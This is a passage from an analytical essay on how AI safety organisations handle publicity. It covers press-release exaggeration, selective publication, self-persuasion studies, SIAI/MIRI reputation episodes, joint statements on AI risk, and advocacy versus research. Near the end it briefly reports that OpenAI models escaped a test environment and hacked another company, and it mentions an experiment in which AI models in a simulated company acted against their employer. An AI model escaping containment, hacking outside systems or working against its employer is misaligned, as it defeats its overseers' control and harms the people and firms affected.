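Scientists share responsibility for overstated press releases, because they usually help draft them and have to approve them. In a preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists told Sumner and colleagues that their own releases went beyond what they thought the science justified. The releases had changed what these scientists said but not what they believed. Much of the overstatement begins before a press officer is involved. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, looked at 168 releases on correlational research and estimated that 40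 percent of the underlying journal articles already made causal claims.

The finding about causal claims has been replicated in later samples, but the finding about advice has not. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison on research from 2014 and 2015 in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*. They found that exaggerated advice in the news was no longer associated with exaggerated advice in the releases. The team now thinks advice is hard to score, because the right wording for doctors may not be right for newspaper readers.

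Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tried to test by experiment whether more accurate press releases get less news coverage. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases just before publication. For some releases, chosen at random, the researchers suggested matching the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence. For others they suggested adding an explicit statement about cause and effect, such as a warning that an observational study can't show that wine caused the participants' cancers. Some releases got both suggestions, and a control group got only an irrelevant change of word, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could ignore any of the suggestions.

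Press releases made the news at the same rate, 55 percent, with or without suggestions about their claims. This is only weak evidence that careful wording does not reduce coverage, because the press offices had already become more careful. Main claims matched the evidence in 91 percent of the releases eligible for suggestions and 82 percent of the rest, a difference unlikely to have produced a visible change in coverage.

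The explicit statements gave a better test, since they appeared in 40 percent of releases where the team could suggest them and in 17 percent of the others. Coverage was 53 percent in the first group and 56 percent in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. If the statements caused that three-point drop, each one lowered a release's chance of coverage by roughly 13 points (3 divided by the 23-point gap in how often they appeared). Releases that actually contained such a statement did better than those without, 66 percent against 52, but that comparison wasn't randomized, and press officers may add caveats mainly to studies they expect to do well. Adams and colleagues are right that their results give nobody a good reason to delete a caveat, but they can't rule out a modest loss of coverage from keeping one. They also found that about a fifth of news stories included a caveat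 when the release had one, compared with fewer than 1 percent when it had none.

Press releases improved for a while after the 2014 study. Bratton and colleagues found causal overstatement in 28 percent of releases in the first half of 2014 and 13 percent in the first half of 2015. Under Holmström and Milgrom's model, we would expect something like this when somebody starts counting errors. But the drop may have had other causes, or 2014 may have been an unusually bad year, since a similar measurement for 2011 gave 19 percent. Ben Goldacre, a doctor who writes about bad science, wanted to make the counting permanent. In a comment that appears in the Science Media Centre's *Bad media releases to blame for media’s exaggerated reporting of health findings*, he proposed that journals treat the press release as part of the scientific publication and print letters about its misrepresentations,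 as they do for the paper.

Errors are harder to count in an AI safety nonprofit's announcements than in a university's press releases. The Cardiff researchers could compare every release with a peer-reviewed paper. A group of five may publish a forecast on its own website, where most people read only the announcement, and a checker has no study design to use in judging which verbs are too strong for an estimate of extinction risk. That should make distortion more likely. But the nonprofit's press officer works near the author and can easily ask questions, while a university press officer barely knows the scientists whose work she promotes.

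A group that wants a minister to take it seriously may also understate its views, as some scientists do, whereas universities have little reason to make a result sound dull. Newspaper coverage gives slow, crude feedback, but a group that chooses video titles by the number of views can find out within hours which exaggerations attract viewers. The weak link between exaggeration and newspaper coverage may therefore not hold for online video.

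### Publishing only the helpful findings

Suppose a group is studying whether a certain safety test misses dangerous AI systems, and starts with even odds that it does. The group makes ten findings. Six of them each double the odds and the other four each halve them. Someone who sees all ten multiplies by two six times and divides by two four times, which gives 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent. If the press office publishes only the six, a reader arrives at 64 to 1, which is more than 98 percent. Nothing in the six published findings is false. (The multiplication assumes that the findings are independent. If several came from the same data, they would deserve less weight together.)

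A reader who knows that the group hides unfavourable findings can correct for it only if she also knows how many it hides. If she knows that the group made ten findings, she can work out that four are missing and get back to odds of 4 to 1. If she thinks there were eight, she gets 16 to 1, and if she thinks there were twelve, she gets even odds. Only the group knows the right number. Selective reporting can also make a danger look smaller. Someone who saw only the four unfavourable findings would put the odds at 1 to 16, or about 6 percent.

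Selection could also change beliefs inside the group. A researcher who made two of the unfavourable findings, and knows the rest of the project only from the website, puts the odds at 16 to 1. A new colleague who has read only the website puts them at 64 to 1. The director, who has read everything, puts them at 4 to 1. Unless he asks for their odds, he may not notice that his staff are far more certain than he is. They will then choose the next studies, and people who think a question is nearly settled have little reason to look for evidence against their answer.

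*OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (eWeek, 2025) reports that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025, frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team also left. People with knowledge of the company said it had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses, and preferred good news, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. All of this comes from anonymous sources who spoke to WIRED, so eWeek's account is second-hand.

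OpenAI denies that it suppresses research. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team's analysis is rigorous and covers disruptions as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in an internal message, writing that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that it is the leading actor in AI, and so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes".

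Friedlander's answer doesn't meet the accusation, because a company can publish more and still choose which findings to release. If the group in the example doubles its work and gets twelve favourable findings and eight unfavourable ones, all twenty together give odds of 16 to 1, but the twelve favourable ones alone give 4,096 to 1. Kwon's message is harder to interpret. He may have meant only that a company that causes a problem should help to solve it as well as describe it. That is reasonable, but it could become an excuse to hold back every finding that has no solution yet. Outsiders would learn much more from a list of the studies the team began, and what happened to each, than from either statement.

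Miles Brundage made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in October 2024, a year before Cunningham complained. He had led a team that worked on readiness for AI with human-level abilities, and he said it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team, which included an economic research group, and spreading its staff across the company. Having two such complaints makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. But neither account includes an example of a finding that the company suppressed, and people who leave an employer often have several reasons.

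The departures themselves could change what a group believes. In the earlier example, the five researchers' estimates ran from 3 to 60 percent. If the one who says 60 gets tired of the press office and resigns, the average falls from about 25 percent to about 16, even though nobody has changed their mind or seen new evidence.

OpenAI sells the product that its economists study, so it has an obvious reason to play down job losses. A nonprofit whose donors fear AI has a reason to leave reassuring results unpublished. Groups on both sides have already been accused of bias. When Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, warned that AI could automate much white-collar work, the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of a strategy "based on fear-mongering", according to eWeek.

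### Arguing for a position until one believes it

Suppose all five researchers in a group put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 percent. Two of them start giving interviews arguing that the danger is serious, and after some months their own estimates have risen to 24 percent. The other three respect their judgement and move halfway towards them, to 22 percent. This raises the group's average to 22.8 percent, although the group has published everything it knows and nobody has learned anything new about AI. If the two who give interviews then treat their colleagues' new estimates as confirmation, the average could keep rising.

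In laboratory experiments, people who have to argue for a position they did not choose tend to move towards it. Psychologists and economists call this self-persuasion. One explanation is that people convince themselves because sincerity makes them more convincing to others. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an experiment in which subjects took an intelligence test and bet money on how well they had done. They became more confident when they learned that they could earn money by persuading others of their ability. The experimenters also raised some subjects' confidence directly, which made them more persuasive.

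Laboratory subjects are often inexperienced and have little at stake. In *Self-Persuasion* (2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele looked for the same effect among people who argue seriously and often. They ran field experiments at four international debating competitions in Munich, Rotterdam, Amsterdam and London, where 473 debaters from 58 countries argued over 19 motions, such as whether to regret the European Union's freedom of movement. Organisers assign the sides at random, and the debaters then have 15 minutes to prepare. Because of the random assignment, debaters' existing beliefs can't explain which side they argue, as they might for campaigners who joined a cause they already believed in.

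The debaters filled in surveys before the competition, after preparing their speeches, and after each debate. They gave the probability that certain factual statements were true, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a prize. For the motion on free movement, one statement was about the share of British respondents in a 2018 survey who saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free zone. Debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. Their own skill couldn't affect those debates, so the answer reflected how strong they thought the case was. They also divided some money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

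Before the draw, the two sides' factual beliefs were the same on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for the motion gave facts that favored it a probability about 7 percentage points higher than debaters arguing against it did. The two sides' confidence in the case differed by about 6 points, and their charity choices hardly differed. The 7 points are the gap between opposing sides, so each side had moved only about half that far from neutral. The effects were about a fifth of the average size in earlier laboratory studies.

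An hour of debate didn't bring the two sides' views back together. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed slightly, to 5 points, while the gap in confidence widened to 8, and neither change was statistically significant. The debaters had listened, since in the two online competitions they could name more arguments for the other side afterwards than before. They also seem to have learned from the debate on matters where they had no position to defend, because disagreements that came from politics did shrink. Debaters' political leanings shifted their factual beliefs by about 4.6 points before the debates and by only 1.4 afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that this was because many people were arguing against their own politics, so nothing in the debate reinforced those leanings.

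Paying more for accurate answers didn't clearly reduce the bias. At the online competitions, the gap in factual beliefs was about the same whether the prize was 5 euros or 50. More experienced debaters showed about half the effect on factual beliefs, but experience made no difference to their confidence in the case. Knowing about the bias also gave little protection. The judges, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted the gap in confidence almost exactly and overestimated the gap in factual beliefs by about a third.

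Part of the explanation is a one-sided search for arguments, which resembles selective publication but happens in one person's head. During preparation, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that this search accounted for 14 percent of the effect on factual beliefs and 44 percent of the effect on confidence. The debaters knew they had just spent a quarter of an hour looking for arguments on one side, but they didn't fully allow for this when judging what they found. A press officer who spends an afternoon collecting replies to a critic is doing the same kind of search.

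There are good reasons to expect a weaker effect in a research group. Debaters have minutes to decide what they think about facts they mostly can't check, while a researcher has months and colleagues who can correct her. The debaters were also about 21 on average and wanted to win, and Schwardmann and colleagues caution that people who are trying to reach agreement may behave differently. But a spokesman for an AI safety group defends the same side for years, while the debaters got a new motion every round. In the online competitions, about 80 percent of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day, and nobody followed the debaters for longer. A researcher whose views on extinction risk had drifted also wouldn't get an early result that showed her the error. And because she probably believed in the danger before her first interview, self-persuasion would push her further in a direction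 she already favoured. The experiments didn't test this, because they assigned sides at random.

This effect doesn't depend on having a press office. A researcher who argues on LessWrong every evening that AI will kill everyone is also defending a position. A press officer could protect the researchers by doing the arguing herself, a division of labour that Holmström and Milgrom suggested. Large universities can afford that, but when a group has only five people, a reporter usually wants to talk to the person who made the estimate.

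It may help a small group if its researchers write down their estimates, with dates, before anyone asks them to defend one in public. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of people argued the two sides of a fictitious lawsuit. The pairs disagreed more about what would be fair if they learned their side before reading the case than if they learned it afterwards. A later replication found an effect about half as large.

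## What neglecting outreach cost, and what outreach gained

A research group could avoid most of these distortions by rarely talking to outsiders, but outsiders build most AI systems and write the laws. If the group's mission depends on persuading them, it loses something whenever it puts off a capable person, such as a talented engineer who goes to work on something else or a minister's adviser who throws away an invitation. A director who knows that a communications professional could prevent some of these losses, but refuses the help to keep her researchers' thinking pure, has made a choice that could lead to other people's deaths.

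Someone who takes this view can still accept that PR biases researchers. If arguing in public raises a group's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 24 percent, the change probably doesn't affect whether a government should act. But if nobody in government has heard of the group, even an accurate estimate won't affect what the government does.

### Sinick and the Singularity Institute

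Jonah Sinick, a graduate student in pure mathematics who wrote on LessWrong as multifoliaterose, applied this argument to SIAI in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010). He had met many smart people who he wished would take existential risk more seriously. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky didn't believe his claims, and Sinick thought this had made them less willing to consider the subject than if they had never heard of him. As an example of the remarks he blamed, Sinick quoted Yudkowsky on what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Yudkowsky said that Michael Vassar, SIAI's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and that a colleague would look out for another Yudkowsky, though he didn't know of anyone who could fill that role.

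Sinick thought such remarks did harm even if they were true, because outsiders couldn't check them and would suspect a bid for status. A listener who can't believe one claim thinks less of the speaker, and then of the speaker's cause. Other people avoid the subject because they don't want to be associated with it. Sinick concluded that Yudkowsky had increased existential risk, and that giving money to SIAI probably did more harm than good. Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at SIAI, thought the institute had done some harm of this kind but more good. Sinick understood Vassar to think that people who gave up on existential risk because of such remarks were too irrational to be much use, but allowed that he might have misunderstood him.

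Sinick advised donors to withhold their money and tell SIAI that they would give it only if the staff took great care to avoid claims that people found incredible. That would put researchers under the pressure that Salamon later warned about, because what people find incredible depends on the audience. But in the comments, Sinick restated his point as a rule: SIAI members shouldn't express controversial views without abundant evidence. A colleague could check a draft against that rule without knowing who would read it, so it is close to a fixed standard in Salamon's sense. Sinick also thought some of Yudkowsky's claims were false, and SIAI could have corrected those without a press officer.

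One reader replied that tailoring a statement to one audience can drive away another that matters more. If Yudkowsky kept quiet about his stranger ideas, he might lose the people they had attracted. A donor would also eventually ask him directly whether SIAI's work did more good than anyone else's, and he could hardly answer that he lacked the evidence to convince a typical smart person. Sinick answered that revealing certain things only when asked was standard PR practice. He was also fairly certain that SIAI's statements were already driving away the people it most needed.

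Other readers cared less about the average listener. One said he would rather have a few really good allies than many mediocre ones who think "oh, cool" and do nothing. In an invented example, a blunt essay shown to 1,000 strangers wins 10 committed supporters and puts off 300, while a diplomatic one wins 3 and puts off 50. The blunt essay gains 7 more supporters and loses 250 more listeners, so it is the better choice only if one supporter is worth more than about 36 listeners. That may have been true for SIAI in 2010, when it hoped to assemble a small team and build a safe AI itself, but it is much less likely to be true for a group that wants a law passed.

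Sinick wrote three more posts after his complaint, and by the start of October he was writing about his own manner in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*. He listed eight mistakes. He had started during the Singularity Summit, SIAI's conference, when the staff were too busy to reply. He had criticised without praising, written while upset, and got personal. He also hadn't shown his drafts to anyone who supported SIAI. When he later talked at length with Shulman, he found he had misread some of SIAI's policies and hadn't known about activities he considered valuable. Showing a draft to the people it criticises is ordinary PR advice, and in this case it would have made the posts more accurate.

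Sinick also answered Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who had told him that changing one's apparent confidence is equivalent to lying. He pointed out that a writer who gives his reasons before his conclusion sounds less sure than one who starts with the conclusion, yet neither is lying.

In February 2014 he added a note to the original post. He said he had written it from a "somewhat unrepresentative picture" of SIAI, and that his concerns, though legitimate, had mattered less than he thought and didn't apply to MIRI in 2014. Without this note, the post is incomplete evidence of how bad PR harmed the field.

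### GiveWell asks for achievements

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had doubts about SIAI before Sinick published his. Several readers had asked Karnofsky about the institute. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but he didn't consider SIAI a strong opportunity for donors. He stayed interested in the cause after rejecting the group, which Sinick feared most people wouldn't do.

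In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed SIAI's staff. The institute was spending around $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Karnofsky observed that many impressive people were loosely connected with SIAI, for instance as speakers at its conference, but few explicitly endorsed its mission and its ability to carry it out. The staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as people who did. Tallinn had gone around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of SIAI's ideas and found none.

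Karnofsky also wanted to see achievements that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, publications or commercial products. The staff said they were trying to publish in academic journals, but that releasing knowledge useful for building advanced AI could work against their mission. Karnofsky suggested harmless products, such as translation software. He didn't think the mission required such achievements, but he argued that people with rare insight ought to be able to produce something impressive, and that trying would make them accountable to "something other than your own intuitions". The staff called this a fair perspective for an outsider.

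His doubts cost SIAI little at the time, because the staff told him they had no immediate plans for more money, but they may have cost more later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then ran, gave MIRI $3.75 million, partly because MIRI had finally produced the kind of achievement he had asked for, a result that an outside machine learning researcher reviewed very favourably.

Supporters of SIAI made similar suggestions. In 2011, a LessWrong user described in *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?* how a hostile celebrity could portray the community as a cult that frightened people into donating. He suggested defences such as avoiding jargon, publishing SIAI's finances in an accessible form and paying independent experts to review its work. A commenter replied that a visitor looking for SIAI's accomplishments would find no peer-reviewed journal article after ten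 years. The same commenter thought SIAI was almost a decade ahead of academic machine ethics, partly because it hadn't spent time writing such articles.

Most of what these critics called a public relations problem was a shortage of evidence that outsiders could check. Fixing it would have taken researchers' time, but it wouldn't have required anyone to hold back their views.

### The basilisk, and guilt by association

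People most often bring up an incident from July 2010. A LessWrong user called Roko posted a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped create it. On that reasoning, reading about the idea could put someone in danger. Yudkowsky rebuked Roko, deleted the post and banned discussion of it. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a look.

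In the comments on Sinick's post the following month, a newcomer called the basilisk affair an "extreme PR disaster". He wrote that a stranger who read about it would be irrational not to suspect "some loony cult thing". A second reader agreed and said he now gave SIAI a lower chance of success. Another doubted that anyone outside LessWrong would ever hear of it or publish a dramatic account. *Slate* published one in 2014, and many people have since heard of the basilisk without knowing anything else about LessWrong.

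A commenter who supported the critic's 2022 call for PR professionals gave two examples of the effects of bad publicity. The commenter's brother had decided not to worry about AI because Yudkowsky, the best-known alarmist in the field, struck him as "culty", mainly because of Roko's basilisk. The commenter also knew of a person with enormous cultural influence who had been curious about the community but looked no further after a Google researcher said it was associated with the far right. The critic himself mentioned David Gerard, one of the community's prominent opponents, and said Gerard had left over a discussion of race and IQ.

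One commenter objected that a group trying to stop dangerous technology will make enemies of the people building it. The critic replied that the group's prominent enemies weren't those people. Warning about AI doesn't require discussing race and IQ, the critic argued, so making those enemies did nothing for the mission. Another commenter protested that every statement alienates someone, including creationists, and the critic answered that a group can still avoid the worst offences.

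It is hard to say whether a professional would have prevented the basilisk affair. The brother's defender thought he would have seen the trouble coming, since suppressing something usually draws attention to it. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky couldn't have known that a journalist would describe the episode so inaccurately. An adviser who foresaw the publicity would have told Yudkowsky to leave the post up or remove it quietly. Neither would have harmed anyone's thinking, because neither requires a researcher to hide an opinion about AI.

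### What would measure the loss

These cases are all anecdotes from people who were already worried about the community's manner. On the other side, one reader told Sinick that he had become interested in existential risk only because Yudkowsky's essays on rationality impressed him. Sinick replied that his claim was about the average effect, but neither of them had a figure for it.

To estimate the loss, we would need to know how many people came across the group's claims, what share of them contributed, and what share would have contributed if the group had put those claims differently. Suppose 10,000 capable people read about AI risk, and 1 percent would work on it after a tactful introduction but only 0.8 percent after a tactless one. The tactless introduction would lose the field 20 people, which would have been a lot in 2010. Nobody would notice that difference by talking to friends,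 and a randomized experiment would need about 35,000 readers per introduction to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

She could measure something more common, such as whether people finish an article or sign up for a course. If 20 percent sign up after one version and 16 percent after the other, about 1,500 readers for each would be enough to detect the difference. She would then have to assume that the people who sign up are the ones who might later do useful work, which Vassar reportedly doubted. Asking current researchers what nearly put them off wouldn't solve the problem either, because the survey would miss the people who left.

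### Three joint statements

The gains from organised outreach are easier to see, because organisers publish lists of signatures. A joint statement shows officials and reporters that a view has respectable supporters, and it keeps each signatory from looking like a lone eccentric. To collect signatures, organisers have to find wording that many people will accept.

Suppose the five researchers whose estimates run from 3 to 60 percent want to issue a statement together. Two of them can sign a statement that the risk is at least 30 percent, four can sign "at least 10 percent", and all five can sign "at least 3 percent". A reader of the unanimous version learns that five experts agree, but not that one of them thinks catastrophe is more likely than not.

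The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, about 600 words long, on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. By the institute's account, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't. Their reasons included the risks of propaganda, lost jobs and losing control of civilisation.

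Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, which eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Anyone could sign on the website, and the checks on signatures were poor at first. Someone added the name of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagreed with the letter and had to say so publicly.

The demand was specific enough to put off people on both sides. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors, whose research the letter cited, complained that it focused on imagined future dangers and neglected the harm AI was already doing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it lacked technical detail about where to pause. No leading laboratory paused, and within four months Musk had announced an AI company of his own. Later that year, two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec,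 contacted the first hundred signatories and found that relatively few were worried about a threat to humanity's survival, although the press had widely treated the letter as a warning of one.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at Cambridge, initiated the next statement, which the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. It is a single 22-word sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, explained that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. The short statement allowed people to sign even if they disagreed about how AI might cause extinction and what to do about it.

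More than 350 researchers and executives had signed the statement when the centre released it, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September. The British government announced an international summit on AI safety eight days after the release, though officials must have started planning it earlier. The statement put extinction on the agenda, but it did not commit the signatories' companies to anything.

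In July 2026, employees of the AI companies warned in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that companies might be close to automating AI research and that AI could then advance too quickly for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination* (2026). It had more than 1,200 signatures within a day or so.

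Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a post in his newsletter on AI, praised the letter's drafting and identified three choices that made it easier to sign. The organisers asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, wrote of "pacing" development where earlier campaigners had written of a pause or a shutdown, and didn't spell out the existential danger. Mowshowitz would have gone further, but he thought they had said about as much as they could without losing signatures. The organisers also paid attention to small details of presentation. An OpenAI employee well known online as "roon" reported that he had signed with his real name, but the organisers decided the pseudonym was cooler.

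Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The signatories disagreed about a good deal. The Decoder highlighted Danny Sawyer of Google, who called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the statement's website that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to slow down to survive. The website has 76 such comments, so readers can find some of what the shared statement leaves out.

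Most people saw only the news coverage. Gold (2026) wrote in the first sentence of a CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development*, that staff had urged the government to slow AI down, and mentioned the request for tools in the second. Asking for the means to slow AI down, rather than for a slowdown, won signatures from people who would have refused to call for a slowdown, but CNN still reported that they had called for one.

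Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, though OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (Reuters, 2026, *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks of advanced AI*). By mid-September, Amodei had published an essay urging companies to slow the pace, and other major developers had backed him, while policymakers' reactions were mixed (White, 2026, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development as safety concerns grow*). The signatures do not explain all of this. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, and in June Anthropic had already called for laboratories to consider a coordinated pause.

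The pause letter, which demanded the most, got by far the most signatures because anyone could sign it. Later organisers won the support of people who run the AI companies by cutting content. The Center for AI Safety's statement kept the word "extinction" but made no specific demand, while *Pacing the Frontier* made a modest demand and left out extinction. So far, no statement signed by the heads of the leading companies has both named extinction as the danger and asked them to stop anything.

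### Is political will the bottleneck?

In the summer of 2026 the head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, argued that the field now lacks political will more than it lacks research. He disclosed at the start that his organisation does the kind of advocacy he wants more of, and told readers they could treat this as a conflict of interest or as two years of data.

He argues that inventing more precautions won't help much while companies ignore the ones researchers already know about. Under competitive pressure, companies will adopt these precautions only if governments require them. He thinks governments won't, because most of the people who would have to decide have never had the danger explained to them. He thinks between 100 and 1,000 people matter most, and that convincing them takes repeated conversations. He cites an estimate that American work on AI governance employs 3.6 researchers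 for every advocate. He would like at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many.

The figures need some care. The ratio comes from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that itself failed to find funding. He reported that a search for exact phrases found mentions of existential risk in under 1 percent of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. A reader then found that about 7 percent raised the broader worry of losing control of AI, and he added the correction. To show what political will could achieve, he used a forecast by Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45 percent to 7 percent. Greenblatt replied that he now expected a much smaller reduction, and the estimate of the risk with an agreement became 19 percent. That would still be a very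 large benefit if the forecast is reliable.

One commenter doubted that the known precautions are sufficient. The head of CeSIA agreed that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but thought the way to find out where today's measures fail was to apply them. Dean Ball, a policy writer now at OpenAI, worries instead that governments in a hurry will lock in bad rules. The head of CeSIA thinks he and Ball disagree mainly because Ball's estimate of the danger is lower. If so, better evidence about the danger might settle the disagreement, but more advocacy won't. Ball did sign *Pacing the Frontier* a few weeks later, arguing that it would be negligent to have no plan for slowing down if that proved necessary.

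Another objection is that events persuade officials better than advocates do. The head of CeSIA conceded that Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities, may have done more for political awareness of cyber risks than every civil society group combined. He added that officials worried only about hacking, and that they must already understand a danger to recognise a warning of it. But he also relies on research in his own presentations to policymakers. He always shows them an experiment in which AI models placed in a simulated company acted against their employer, because he has found nothing more convincing.

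His advice on repetition also conflicts with his advice on unity. He observes that officials take a problem seriously once they hear about it from several independent sources, and he wants funders to stop treating overlap between groups as waste. But he also wants the groups to agree on a few shared demands and present them together. A minister who then hears the same request from six organisations may count it as six independent judgements when it is closer to one.

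## Saying less in public than in private

A joint statement leaves things out because its signatories disagree. Many AI safety groups also soften what they say when they speak only for themselves, because they want officials and reporters to keep taking them seriously. A legislator who mistakes the softened version for a group's full view will prepare for a much smaller danger than its members fear. Fact-checkers won't catch what a group left out, because they check only the claims it makes.

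People who have argued for saying less in public have mostly done so for reasons other than respectability, and those reasons justify less silence than one might think.

### Why some groups chose to speak less

In 2007 Holden Karnofsky wrote on his blog that large foundations showed "mind-blowing arrogance" when they kept their data and reasoning confidential. He believed useful knowledge was spread so widely that foundations should publish their thinking in detail and invite everyone to comment. He also thought they had little to lose by doing so, because they don't answer to the public. Ten years later he was running Open Philanthropy and had changed his mind, for reasons he gave in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* (Karnofsky, 2017).

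He was most surprised by how little he had learned from strangers. His team had published its reasoning for nearly a decade and received plenty of valuable criticism, but most of it came from a few well-informed people who followed the work closely and tended to know the staff. He could hardly think of a case where a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed the team's view. He had also come to see greater drawbacks to publishing. A good reputation helped Open Philanthropy hire people and consult experts, and some readers looked for sentences to quote in bad faith. Careless posts could also offend the insiders whose criticism he valued most.

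Karnofsky acknowledged that a sceptic could say he had wanted openness when he was an outsider short of information, and lost interest once he could get that information privately. He agreed that this was part of the explanation, but thought the other factors mattered more. He still wanted to publish, because writing clarified his thinking and newcomers needed somewhere to learn if they were to become informed critics. He showed drafts to the people he criticised, but refused changes that would have him state anything he didn't believe to be true and fair. His reasons support publishing less often and more carefully, but they don't justify publishing a milder opinion than one holds.

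A commenter pointed out that Karnofsky had mostly considered the gains and losses to Open Philanthropy. As an organisation becomes more expert, it learns less from explaining itself, while other people learn more from its explanations. So a funder that considers only its own side will stop explaining itself when others have the most to learn from it. Another critic found some of Karnofsky's posts vague, and thought this was because he was trying to write things nobody could object to.

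Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism was more worried about how ideas change as people pass them on. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) sorts ways of spreading an idea by their fidelity, meaning how much of the idea survives when someone passes it on. At the low end of the scale is the children's game of telephone, where the message changes with every whisper. At the high end is a forwarded email, which arrives word for word. Effective altruism consists of many nuanced ideas that depend on one another, and some methods lose the nuance or the connections between the ideas.

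Suppose 1,000 readers of a newspaper article repeat its argument, but only 200 get it right. After a seminar, 50 people repeat the argument and 45 get it right. If garbled versions do no harm, the article does much more good. But if each garbled version undoes a quarter of the good that a correct one does, the article's 800 garbled versions cancel out its 200 correct ones, while the seminar still does about as much good as 44 correct versions. The two do equal good when the harm from a garbled version is about a fifth of the good from a correct one.

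Vaughan later acknowledged that the post hadn't considered how much harm different misunderstandings do, and thought that effective giving was a fairly safe idea to spread. Spreading ideas about AI risk may be less safe. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander blamed MIRI's early publicity for helping to start the race to build powerful AI. MIRI had told Silicon Valley that superintelligence would be immensely powerful and would then destroy the world, and Alexander suspected that investors had listened mainly to the part about power. Someone else in the discussion called this quite unfair to MIRI. Still, an investor who remembers only that part is a good example of how a garbled message can do real damage.

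The fidelity model supports choosing seminars over headlines, but it does not support understatement. People at a seminar hear the whole argument, including the alarming parts. Like a headline, a bland statement to a legislator has low fidelity, because the group itself has left out most of its view.

MIRI had cut back its outreach a few years earlier, though anyone who wanted to know what it thought about the danger could still find out. From about 2006 to 2012, according to its own history, it mainly tried to build communities concerned with existential risk and clear reasoning. It decided to do less outreach in mid-2012, when it began negotiating the sale of its conference, the Singularity Summit, according to its *2013 in Review*. Part of the reason was that it thought others were better placed to do this work. MIRI (2013) observed that other groups' outreach benefited from the prestige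 of elite universities, which it couldn't match, and mentioned the press coverage that Cambridge's new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had received in November 2012. MIRI also expected mathematics to win over academics more easily. The mathematicians John Baez and Timothy Gowers were discussing its first mathematical result online within hours.

### The charge of cowardice

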